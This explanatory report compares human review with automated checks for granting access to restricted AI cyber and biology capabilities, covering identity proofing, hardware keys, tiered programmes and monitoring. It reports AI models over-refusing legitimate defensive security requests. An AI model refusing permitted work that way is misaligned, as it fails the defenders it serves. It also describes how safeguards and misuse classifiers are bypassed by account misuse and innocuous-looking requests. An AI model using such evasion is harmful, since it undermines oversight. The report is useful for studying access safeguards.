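# Whether access to powerful AI systems can safely be granted by automated checks instead of people

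## What an access decision consists of, and what automating it would mean

A restricted capability is something a large AI model can do that its developer withholds from ordinary users because it could cause serious harm. In 2026 much of the argument about such capabilities concerned computer security, because the newest models had become very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic reported in April that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model only to a limited group of organisations.

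A developer can grant access to such a capability in two ways. Under human-granted access, a person at the developer, or at a body acting for it, approves each case. Under automated access control, software grants, limits or withdraws access by fixed rules, without a person deciding each case. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in April 2026 that it wanted software to take over more of these decisions. Whether that is safe depends a good deal on which decisions OpenAI means, because "access" covers several loosely related ones.

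### Why the wording of a request settles so little

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its owner did not intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Defenders have to find vulnerabilities before they can repair them, and they often run an exploit to confirm that the repair works. Attackers do much the same work up to the last step. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" may intend either to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it. Capabilities that serve both purposes are called dual-use.

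*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates this problem with an example from biology. A question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants a virus that escapes immunity. A safety system that reads only the question has to respond to both in the same way. If it refuses, it fails the researcher (an over-refusal), and if it answers, it helps the attacker (an under-refusal). Under-refusals also add up, since an attacker can split a plainly harmful request into innocent-looking questions and collect the answers.

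The model could take the user's explanation into account. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models treat such explanations when the purpose is beyond doubt. It analysed 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused, deflected or watered down 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 21.8% when a student had added a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% otherwise. Students may have explained themselves mostly when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers also resubmitted refused prompts without the statement. Refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because a model that declines a prompt once may accept it on a second try.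 All three models in the study date from 2024.

A better model would not remove the underlying problem. An attacker can type "I am authorised" as easily as anyone else, so a model that gave the claim weight would also give it weight when an attacker made it. Campbell and colleagues recommend that developers train models to infer intent from longer stretches of conversation. That would probably reduce needless refusals, but the evidence would still come from the person whose purpose is in doubt.

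*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance rather than its stated purpose. The framework rates how far the answer would advance an attack, how risky that attack would be, how complex the work is, how much a defender would gain, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A developer can use ratings like these to allow many requests for everyone without identifying users. The ratings help less when a request rates high for both attack and defence, as with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw. A developer who knows nothing about the users must then either help all of them or refuse them all.

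Developers have to choose which uses to restrict, and their choices can be odd. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) that its generally available models block most cyber work. The models still allow "vulnerability finding in owned source code", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), although nothing in a pasted file proves who owns it.

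Access control bases decisions partly on evidence from outside the conversation, called trust signals, such as the health of the user's device, the history of the account, or a verified employer.

### The five steps

The term "access control" loosely covers five separate jobs. Identity proofing links an account to a real person or organisation, for example through an identity document and a face check. Authorisation is the decision about what that user may do. Authentication checks at each sign-in that the user is still the one the developer approved. Monitoring tracks what the user does with the model, and revocation narrows or ends access if something goes wrong.

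The word "authorisation" causes some confusion in security work because it can mean either a developer's approval for a researcher to use a capability or a computer system owner's consent for her to attack that system as a test. The owner's consent is better called permission to test, since a researcher can have the developer's approval without it.

A developer can automate any one of these jobs and leave the rest to people. For decades, software has checked office workers' logins to accounts that a manager decided to give them. Software could instead approve every applicant who meets a rule, with an analyst later reviewing any activity that looks suspicious. OpenAI used both software and people from the start of Trusted Access for Cyber, which launched in February 2026 and is now called Daybreak, with a Blue and a Red tier. The company verified individuals' identities automatically and ran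 an invitation-only route for teams that wanted more permissive models.

Even if software decided every individual case, people would still decide much about how each kind of case is handled. For example, in a scheme that Wybitul proposes, which was untested when he published it, a developer and experts in the field first sort sensitive material into categories and set the proof that a user must supply for each. Software then classifies what the model is about to write, checks whether the user has supplied that proof, and responds with anything from extra logging to a refusal.

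### One request, followed through

Suppose a security researcher wants to test her employer's fix for a published vulnerability in a widely used web framework. She asks a model for a proof of concept, a small working exploit that demonstrates the flaw. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 7 May 2026) compares the responses two types of account got to this kind of request. An ordinary account got either a warning that the chat looked like a security risk or an offer of safer help, such as a tool that detects affected versions. An account with trusted access got the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable practice server to run it on.

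To get such an account that spring, an individual photographed a government identity document, and an outside firm, Persona, processed the photo, according to Willison's blog post on OpenAI's announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI describes this identity proofing as automated. An employer that wanted access for a whole team had to go through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Passing the check shows that a real person with that document is behind the account, but not what that person plans to do. Wybitul says such checks cost under two dollars a user and expects them mainly to deter people and leave records for investigators.

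Approval by either route gave customers only reduced refusals, a setting in which the model declines fewer security requests. This is enough for the researcher to obtain the proof of concept, but not to have the model run the exploit against a live website. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT‑5.5 with trusted access declined to do that and offered to help check systems the user owns. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a variant that OpenAI trained to be more permissive, went ahead. OpenAI was offering that variant only in a limited preview, to defenders of critical infrastructure.

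The decision about the live website also depends on whether its owner agreed, which no identity document shows. OpenAI wrote in the same post that wider access requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work has permission. Software could check permission if the owner supplied an attestation, which is a signed statement about a key, device, program or organisation that another party's software can verify. Without something like this, a program that approves the researcher based on her passport has checked only who she is.

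An approved account is worth stealing, so authentication matters more for her than for an ordinary customer. Software decides at every sign-in whether to let her in, and nobody proposes having people do this instead. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a hardware key. Organisations could instead declare that their own sign-in systems resist phishing, in which case OpenAI relied on their word.

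While she works, automated systems called misuse classifiers still read requests or outputs and flag or block suspected misuse. They run at a looser setting for approved users but still block activity such as password theft and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April, adds a slower check in which the company reviews activity afterwards and compares it with intelligence about known attackers. The company has little to review when a customer has zero data retention, meaning that the developer does not store prompts and outputs. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these customers' access to its permissive models.

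If monitoring finds a problem, the developer can restrict or remove access. OpenAI's plan lists stricter blocking, lower quotas, a forced sign-in, a lower tier and removal, but doesn't specify whether a person or a program chooses among them. Having to sign in again by mistake would delay the researcher by a minute, while mistaken removal during a break-in at her company would leave her without the tool when she most needs it. A developer might therefore reasonably automate forced sign-ins long before removals.

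Software already handled much of the process in this example. The hard part is authorisation for the more dangerous tiers, and a test by Anthropic indicates how much that decision can affect what a model will do. Help Net Security reported in October that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multistage attack exercises, with the safeguards set for different access tiers. Without approved access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, a tier for work such as malware analysis, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, which adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These are a developer's own figures on a single benchmark, and they measure what the settings let through, not what approved people go on to do. Still,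 letting a program grant Red Team Access would be a serious step, since completed attacks rose from 0 to 34 out of 50 with that approval.

### What the two companies wanted in spring 2026

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026), OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as strong identity verification, to guide who gets the more advanced capabilities, and it spoke of "automating these processes over time". It did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Part of the reason was scale, since the company was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Speed was another reason, because according to the action plan, attackers will not wait while a very small number of approved partners get the best tools. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, made the fairness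 argument to reporters, saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*).

The fairness argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company that writes the criteria still decides centrally which kinds of people get in. A rule that requires a particular certificate, for example, shuts out everyone who cannot obtain one. Wybitul, who favours such rules, concedes this and suggests manual approval as a stopgap for researchers in that position. Fixed criteria do offer consistency. Applicants can learn the rule in advance, though so can attackers, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it.

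Anthropic was more restrictive that spring. It wrote on 7 April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it first had to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Its partner programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, a CNN report from late April, Gold called the two approaches a sharp contrast and said Anthropic was restricting access to slow an arms race that hackers' use of AI had set off. In the same report, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said that the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools".

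The companies disagreed more about what had to exist first than about the goal. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release. One week later the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that block hacking uses, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By October Anthropic too was offering tiers of access, and it expected many companies that do defensive work to qualify for the lowest tier.

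OpenAI meanwhile reserved its most permissive models for customers it had vetted. It introduced GPT‑6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that a small number of approved customers would get it first. Automating access to the top tier was still an aim nearly seven months after the April statement.

### The two questions

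Whether OpenAI, or anyone else, should go further depends on whether an automated decision is at least as safe as the human decision it replaces, and on what evidence would show that it is.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, so a program should be judged against their record, not against perfection. Any developer will admit some share of the applicants it should refuse (the false acceptance rate) and turn away some share of the legitimate ones (the false rejection rate). A program that matches the reviewers on both rates could still admit more people who should be refused, because automation changes how many people apply. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers and a program each admit 1% of the applicants they should refuse. If a slow manual queue attracts 100 such applicants a year, one gets in. If a fast automated queue attracts 10,000, 100 get in. A program also repeats its mistakes,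 so an attacker who finds a set of documents that passes can use the same method until someone changes the rule.

Wrongful refusals are easier for a developer to count than wrongful admissions, because researchers who are wrongly refused can complain. Attackers have every reason to keep quiet, so the developer learns that it has admitted one only if monitoring catches the attacker or investigators trace damage back to the account.

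## Access granted by human reviewers

The human decisions that a program would replace follow a fairly standard course. An organisation applies for a restricted capability, or the developer invites it. As due diligence, the developer confirms that the organisation legally exists, looks at how well it secures its own systems and, for the most dangerous capabilities, may want background checks on the staff who will use the model. The applicant also states what it wants the model for. A narrow purpose, such as finding unknown flaws in one piece of software, is easier to judge and gives the approval a natural end. The developer should repeat the checks after approval (revalidation), because companies change owners and staff.

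Reviewers have to keep attackers out and, while a capability is scarce, choose among honest applicants. Under an approach called differential access, a developer shapes who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Applicants first have to meet a baseline: no history of malicious behaviour, no major regulatory violations, a way of overseeing how staff use the model, and some record of resolving security incidents. Reviewers then compare the remaining applicants by criticality, meaning how much damage a successful attack on them would do, and maturity, meaning how well they can protect the model and put it to use.

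The maker of a widely used operating system scores high on both how critical it is and how able it is to use the model. A water utility may also be critical but have nobody who can run the model, so a developer might do more good by approving the security company that protects it. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software could start at once. But such researchers are numerous and hard to oversee, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if the model became more dangerous.

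For the most dangerous capabilities, the default answer is no and the developer picks a few exceptions. Anthropic began Project Glasswing that way.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic selected the first members itself in April 2026. It named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members were to use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Open-source maintainers who were not on the list could apply through a separate programme.

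By June the members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. That month the company added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The company estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations this way relies almost entirely on the criticality test, which few small organisations could pass. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the additions also included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

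In October Anthropic made the project part of a larger scheme with three tiers. The table lists the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of 2 December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
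| Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. However, Glasswing members moved into this tier without fresh approval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic may well have examined them just as closely when they joined, but it admitted them to find and fix flaws in important software. The new tier also covers offensive testing of critical infrastructure, so the move would have been a natural time to revalidate them.

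### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or confirming that a patch works. Its other tier, Daybreak Red, is for authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed), exploit development and similar work. Red reduces refusals on more models and adds models OpenAI built for cybersecurity. Individuals can apply for Blue by passing an identity check and using a hardware sign-in key, but only organisations can apply for Red.

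An organisation that wants either tier first fills in an intake form. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking firm Persona then emails the contact on the form and verifies the business, a step called Know Your Business. OpenAI also checks eligibility and suitability itself, and tells the organisation whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Staff don't get access until the customer's administrators choose which users or projects should have it and switch it on for them.

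OpenAI tells applicants that "approval is not automatic" and that no purchase or contract guarantees access. The phrase may mean only that applicants can be rejected, so it doesn't establish how much of the review a person does. But one factor OpenAI weighs is the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which would be hard to judge by a fixed rule.

Red approval does not cover every model. In November all Red organisations could use GPT‑5.6 Cyber, but they needed a separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that the first GPT‑6 Cyber customers would also face extra identity and account-security requirements. By default, customers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface can connect only from network addresses they have listed in advance. OpenAI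 had reason to be cautious, since it told reporters that the model had developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The separate approval is a kind of revalidation, because a customer that OpenAI trusted with one model has to qualify again for a stronger one.

Both companies restrict biology capabilities in a similar way. OpenAI launched GPT‑Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). IT Brief UK reported that at launch it was only for qualified US enterprise customers, with checks on intended use, governance and safety. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the research preview, stated that a member of OpenAI's team would review each submission, which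 was more explicit than the Daybreak material about who decides. Vetted organisations that need only general-purpose models for biological work can request a separate tier through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, where they describe themselves and their proposed use. Anthropic developed its own biology programme with the US government, and by mid-November scientists could apply through it for the company's newest restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security reviewers can ask for confirmation that a computer system's owner has permitted a test, but a virus has no owner whose consent would settle whether an experiment is legitimate. Biology reviewers therefore have to rely more on the research purpose and the institution's own oversight.

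### What reviewers can and cannot see

Anthropic's requirements for small penetration-testing firms illustrate the kind of evidence a reviewer works with. As of 2 December, Anthropic required a firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof to have been registered for at least a year, to have public information about its services, and to employ at least two testers with certifications in offensive security. The firm also had to supply a statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed.

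Software could check the registration date and probably the certificates. A person helps most with the last item. An experienced tester who reads the report can often tell whether the author has done such work before, and whether a firm of that size could have done the job it describes. She can also call the client to confirm the work, and a forger who filled in every field of a form correctly could still struggle to pass that check.

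This advantage is real but limited. Anthropic asks applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An attacker can also use a language model to write a plausible test report. Much of a careful reviewer's confidence therefore comes from records that a program could also look up. The rest comes mostly from judging the applicant's purpose and from the reference.

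Some reasons for turning an organisation away require judgement. The October version of Anthropic's rules mentions the risks that someone could compel an approved organisation to hand over its access and that customers such as military or intelligence agencies would repurpose the capability. A program could apply a list of countries and industries, but it would treat a university hospital and a weapons laboratory alike if both had the same country and legal form on file, unless whoever wrote the rule had thought of the difference.

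A reviewer sees little of what happens after approval. An in-house team that applies for Red Team Access has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the reviewer never sees the tests. Applicants also attest that they run background checks and use devices they control. The customer then picks the individual users, and Anthropic enforces a cap on their number. If a customer on its developer console exceeds the limit for its tier, every workspace loses access until the customer is back within the limit, but this doesn't detect colleagues taking turns on one account.

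Subcontractors pose a similar problem. Anthropic requires an outside testing firm to apply in its own name, and OpenAI forbids customers from sharing Daybreak access with third parties or selling it to them. The companies can remove a customer who breaks these rules, but a reviewer cannot know whom an applicant will hire after the review.

Reviewers also get little feedback on their mistakes. Anthropic reported how many organisations it had added to Project Glasswing and how many flaws the members had found, but not how many applicants it had refused or how many members it had come to regret admitting. Without those numbers, nobody can estimate the reviewers' false acceptance rate. A developer would need to keep such records before it could compare automated checks with its reviewers.

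### Unauthorised users on the first day

In one publicly reported failure, a small group in a private Discord channel got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's existing access with information leaked from another company. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

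Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no indication that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised its own systems.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, also based on Bloomberg's reporting, said the group kept its requests harmless to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. If so, misuse classifiers would have had little to flag, since a request for a simple website isn't suspicious. The article described the group as still having access on 24 April, more than two weeks after the announcement.

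In the reports, the group got in through a supplier, not by deceiving the people who chose Glasswing's members, so careful selection of Apple or the Linux Foundation made no difference. Reviewers who vet an organisation do not vet everyone that organisation gives access to. Every approved customer has this weakness, and it is probably greater at a company with tens of thousands of employees and its own layers of contractors than at a small testing firm.

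A stricter reviewer would probably not have prevented the incident. Tying access to named people and removing permissions that a contractor's task no longer required would have helped more, and software does this better than people because it can check every account every day. But software that accepts a valid sign-in will also accept it when the wrong person uses it. The incident is therefore evidence against relying on approval alone, whether a person or a program gives it.

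### Arguments over human discretion

The most common complaint about human review is that it takes too long. A two-week wait, for example, is too long to help a company with an intruder in its network. In October Anthropic aimed to answer any application, or ask for more information, within seven business days. By December it had split the queue, with a target of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. It was missing the two-week target because of high demand.

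However, the delay does less harm than you might expect from those figures. Incident response falls under Defense Access, and Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers them for a higher one. The long wait mainly affects penetration testing and exploit development, which teams can often schedule in advance. A firm that wants to test a fix for a newly published flaw has more reason to complain, because attackers may be working on the same flaw that week.

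Scale is a harder problem. Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in the eight weeks after its launch, or roughly 1,000 a year at that pace. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of users to need such capabilities, and approving the first 100,000 would take a century. This somewhat understates how fast human review could be, since Anthropic was deliberately limiting access and more reviewers would have sped up approvals. But even at a hundred times the pace, approving 100,000 users would take a year, and reviewers working that fast would have little time for checks such as calling references.

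Defenders of selective access reply that the number of approved users is the wrong measure, because when the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits without applying for access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, from August 2026, applied the same idea by announcing $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. It also announced an expansion of the verification programme.

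I find the reply convincing for flaws in widely shared code, but much less so for mistakes in how an organisation has set up its own systems. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, the main weakness was a remote-access system that didn't require a second sign-in factor. No software vendor could have patched that for the operator.

Human review also tends to favour large and well-connected firms. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A company with a government-affairs office is better at lobbying than a two-person consultancy. Automated checks would prevent applicants from lobbying whoever decides their case, though they could still lobby the people who write the rules.

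The bias towards size is partly deliberate, because most people run large vendors' software, and partly a result of the kinds of evidence accepted. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access can point to its company's annual report or to a bug bounty programme (payments to outsiders who report flaws) that has run for a year, but a new firm has neither. An automated check that used the same list would turn away the same firms, whereas a reviewer with discretion could admit a talented newcomer whose evidence fits no category. The developers could show whether reviewers use their discretion that way, or mostly for applicants they already know, by publishing whom they approve and refuse.

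The last objection is about who holds the power to grant access. Axios described trusted-access programmes as a new power centre in cybersecurity, and pointed out that selective access also lets the two companies make money from their restricted models while they consider going public. Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest because it also sells Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code and that, according to Anthropic, ran on Mythos 5.2 by mid-November. Under the verification programme, outside companies, some of them competitors, needed Anthropic's approval for each security product they offered customers. As of 2 December, they could not get approval for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic may have sound safety reasons for all these restrictions, but a rejected competitor has no easy way to tell, and if it reapplies after seven days, Anthropic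 decides again.

An outside body could take over decisions about access. When it launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation with public and private members might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. Such a body would have no competing product to protect, and it could hire reviewers who know the security industry better than a model developer does. It would still need time to examine each applicant, so it would not shorten the queue.

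Governments already have some power over who gets access. The US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's top tier, and after Mythos 5 launched in June, it ordered all access to the model suspended. Anthropic then restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Defenders in other countries may wait just as long under government gatekeeping.

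## Automated checks of a person's identity and sign-in key

Individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue deal mostly with software, unlike organisations. The individual path is probably the closest that either company had come to automated access control by November 2026. It failed publicly in August, when researchers who had already passed the checks lost their access.

### The path to Daybreak Blue

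As OpenAI described the path on 21 November 2026, an applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. She turns on Advanced Account Security, an optional ChatGPT setting that replaces the password with stronger sign-in methods. She registers at least two of these methods, including a physical security key, and stores a set of recovery keys. OpenAI then signs her out of every device, and she must sign back in with one of the new methods before starting the identity check. If she passes, she chooses which security key to use for Daybreak and looks up her result.

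| Step | What OpenAI looks at | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Whether the account has an eligible paid plan | Software |
| Account security | Two strong sign-in methods, with passwords switched off | Software |
| Identity | A government document and other signals | Mostly software, run by Persona |
| Security key | The key's model and certification | Software |
| Review | Risk, intended use, value to cybersecurity | Not stated |

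OpenAI does not specify who decides at each step. But its own systems record whether an account has a paid plan or a registered key, and the checklist shows this on screen. OpenAI has called its identity check automated since the programme began.

The final review is harder to classify, as it is for organisations. An applicant who meets every published requirement still can't tell in advance whether she will get access. The first four rows of the table come much closer than the fifth to the objective criteria that OpenAI said in April it wanted.

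In May, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, listed identity verification as the only step for individuals who wanted basic trusted access. By November, the account checks came first, so applicants had to pay for a subscription and buy a sign-in key before learning whether their documents would pass.

### What identity proofing establishes

Remote identity proofing usually combines several tests. Software first examines a photo of the applicant's identity document for signs of forgery, such as missing security features or printed details that don't match the machine-readable lines. A face match then compares the portrait on the document with a new picture of the applicant, since a genuine document may belong to someone else. A liveness test checks that a live person is in front of the camera, not a photograph or recording of the document's owner.

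Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a trade report from July 2026, listed a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and signals such as device health. Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where they typically compare an applicant's details with other records. The report did not mention a face match or a liveness test, although identity-check services usually offer both. Without them, passing would show only that the applicant had a good image of a real document.

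The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grades identity proofing in its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4 (2025), on a scale of three identity assurance levels:

- At level 1, the provider checks the applicant's details against credible records and takes some steps to link them to the applicant.
- Level 2 requires stronger evidence and stricter checks, which software can carry out remotely.
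- At level 3, the applicant attends in a setting that the provider controls, a trained agent deals with her directly, and the provider collects a biometric sample such as a face image or a fingerprint.

OpenAI's check looks most like level 2, but the company's help pages don't list a level for it. If OpenAI named one, outsiders could test the check against that level's requirements.

NIST wrote the guidelines mainly for government services, where a person's identity mostly determines what she may access. Once a tax office knows who someone is, it knows whose file she may open. OpenAI has no list of people entitled to a restricted capability, so after confirming an applicant's identity, it still has to decide whether to give her access. Even level 3 measures only confidence in that identity, so an attacker who applied under his own name with his own passport could pass.

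Knowing a user's name still helps a developer enforce bans, because it can recognise the same document when a banned user returns under a new email address. Without identity proofing, a banned attacker can open another account in a minute. Having to find another identity first probably stops many casual abusers, and it slows down an attacker who wants hundreds of accounts, but it does much less against someone who needs only one.

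### What the security key adds

Identity proofing happens once. OpenAI authenticates users at each later sign-in with FIDO2, a standard that uses cryptography instead of a password.

When the researcher registers her security key, the device creates two matching numbers, a private key and a public key, for use only on OpenAI's site. The device keeps the private key and sends OpenAI the public key. At each sign-in, OpenAI sends a new random string, called a challenge. When she touches the device, it signs the challenge with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. A thief who copied the public key from OpenAI's records couldn't sign in with it, because it can only check signatures, not make them. An old signature wouldn't work either, because each sign-in uses a different challenge.

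The method also resists phishing. The browser passes the website's address to the device, which signs only for the address where the user registered it. A user fooled by a perfect copy of OpenAI's sign-in page can still give away a password, but not a signature that works on the real site.

A passkey is a FIDO2 credential. Many people keep their passkeys on a phone or in a password manager rather than on a separate device, and these may copy the passkeys to their other devices through an online account. This is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the account may get the passkeys too. NIST accepts passkeys that can be copied this way at the second of its three authentication levels, which are separate from its identity levels. The third level requires a private key that can't leave the hardware.

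OpenAI imposed a similar rule on individual Daybreak users. As of 28 November 2026, at least one of a user's keys had to be a physical device with current FIDO2 certification and a private key that nobody can export. OpenAI uses attestation to tell such a device from a passkey on a phone. During registration, the device sends a statement about its model, signed with a separate key that the manufacturer installed. Manufacturers normally put the same signing key into a large batch of devices, so the statement identifies the model but not the buyer. OpenAI refused the TrustKey T110 and T120 models without publishing a reason.

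A valid attestation proves that the device is a genuine key of a known model, and a valid signature proves that it is the device the user registered. Neither proves who is holding it. If the device requires a PIN, only someone who knows the PIN can use it, but the user can tell someone else the PIN.

OpenAI tightened the rule in stages and postponed the last deadline. In June, the rule for users of the most permissive models still accepted software passkeys, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) extended the rule to all individual accounts in Daybreak and required hardware keys from 1 September. The help page still gave that date on 20 August, but by November OpenAI's pages gave 1 October as the deadline for existing users, without explaining the extra month. Users who missed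 the deadline would keep ChatGPT but lose their trusted access.

The stronger protection makes it harder for a user to recover from a mistake. Advanced Account Security switches off account recovery by email and text message, because an attacker may control the user's inbox or phone number. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the account either, so an attacker can't get in by talking them into a reset, as often happens with helpdesks. A user who loses her keys has to enter a recovery key and wait 48 hours. If she has lost the recovery keys too, she may lose the account permanently.

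Software also enforces the rule after approval. A user who turns off Advanced Account Security or removes her last qualifying key can lose access to Daybreak, and turning the setting back on doesn't restore it. She has to repeat the identity check and the review. Even a lapse of a few minutes can lead to this, because OpenAI had weaker evidence of who controlled the account while the protection was off.

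### How the checks fail

Applicants who lie about who they are may present a forged document or a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details into a person who doesn't exist. A face match is little help when a forged document carries the applicant's own portrait, so the document check has to catch the forgery, ideally by comparing the document with the records of the authority that supposedly issued it. If the document is genuine but stolen, the face match and the liveness test have to catch the fraud. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence that the whole process works, and a published accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of fraud it covers.

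Independent tests suggest that the individual parts of an identity check are far from perfect. In 2023 NIST tested 82 programs, from 45 developers, that try to detect fake faces from images alone. Some were good at spotting a particular type of attack, but none detected every type in the test. These results don't give a false acceptance rate for a complete identity check, which would also examine the document and might use better sensors. But a provider's claim to have a liveness test is weak assurance unless the provider names the attacks it has tested.

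The best measurements of false rejection come from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), which tested five commercial products. The 3,991 participants verified themselves remotely with a document and a selfie. One product wrongly rejected about 10.5% of them (plus or minus 4.5 points), with no clear difference between demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. If a developer used a product with the 10.5% rate to check 10,000 honest applicants, about 1,050 would fail on the first try.

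Neither study gives an error rate for the check that OpenAI uses, and OpenAI's help pages don't give one either. Both studies are also old given how quickly image generators have improved, though detection has presumably improved too.

Other applicants present a real identity that belongs to someone else. In June 2025 the US Justice Department described a scheme in which North Korean technology workers and their helpers had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. The scheme shows that a state-backed group can obtain dozens of real identities, and such groups are the ones a developer most wants to keep away from a restricted capability. It is not evidence that automated checks are worse than people, because the employers also had human recruiters and managers.

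A borrowed or sold account is harder still to detect, because it correctly passes every check. The document is genuine, the face belongs to its owner, and the key is the one she registered. A hardware key is less convenient to share than a password, since whoever signs in needs the device, and Advanced Account Security shortens sessions so that users must sign in more often. But the key is meant to protect owners from theft, so it does little to stop one who chooses to rent out her account. Only monitoring the account's activity is likely to reveal the change of user.

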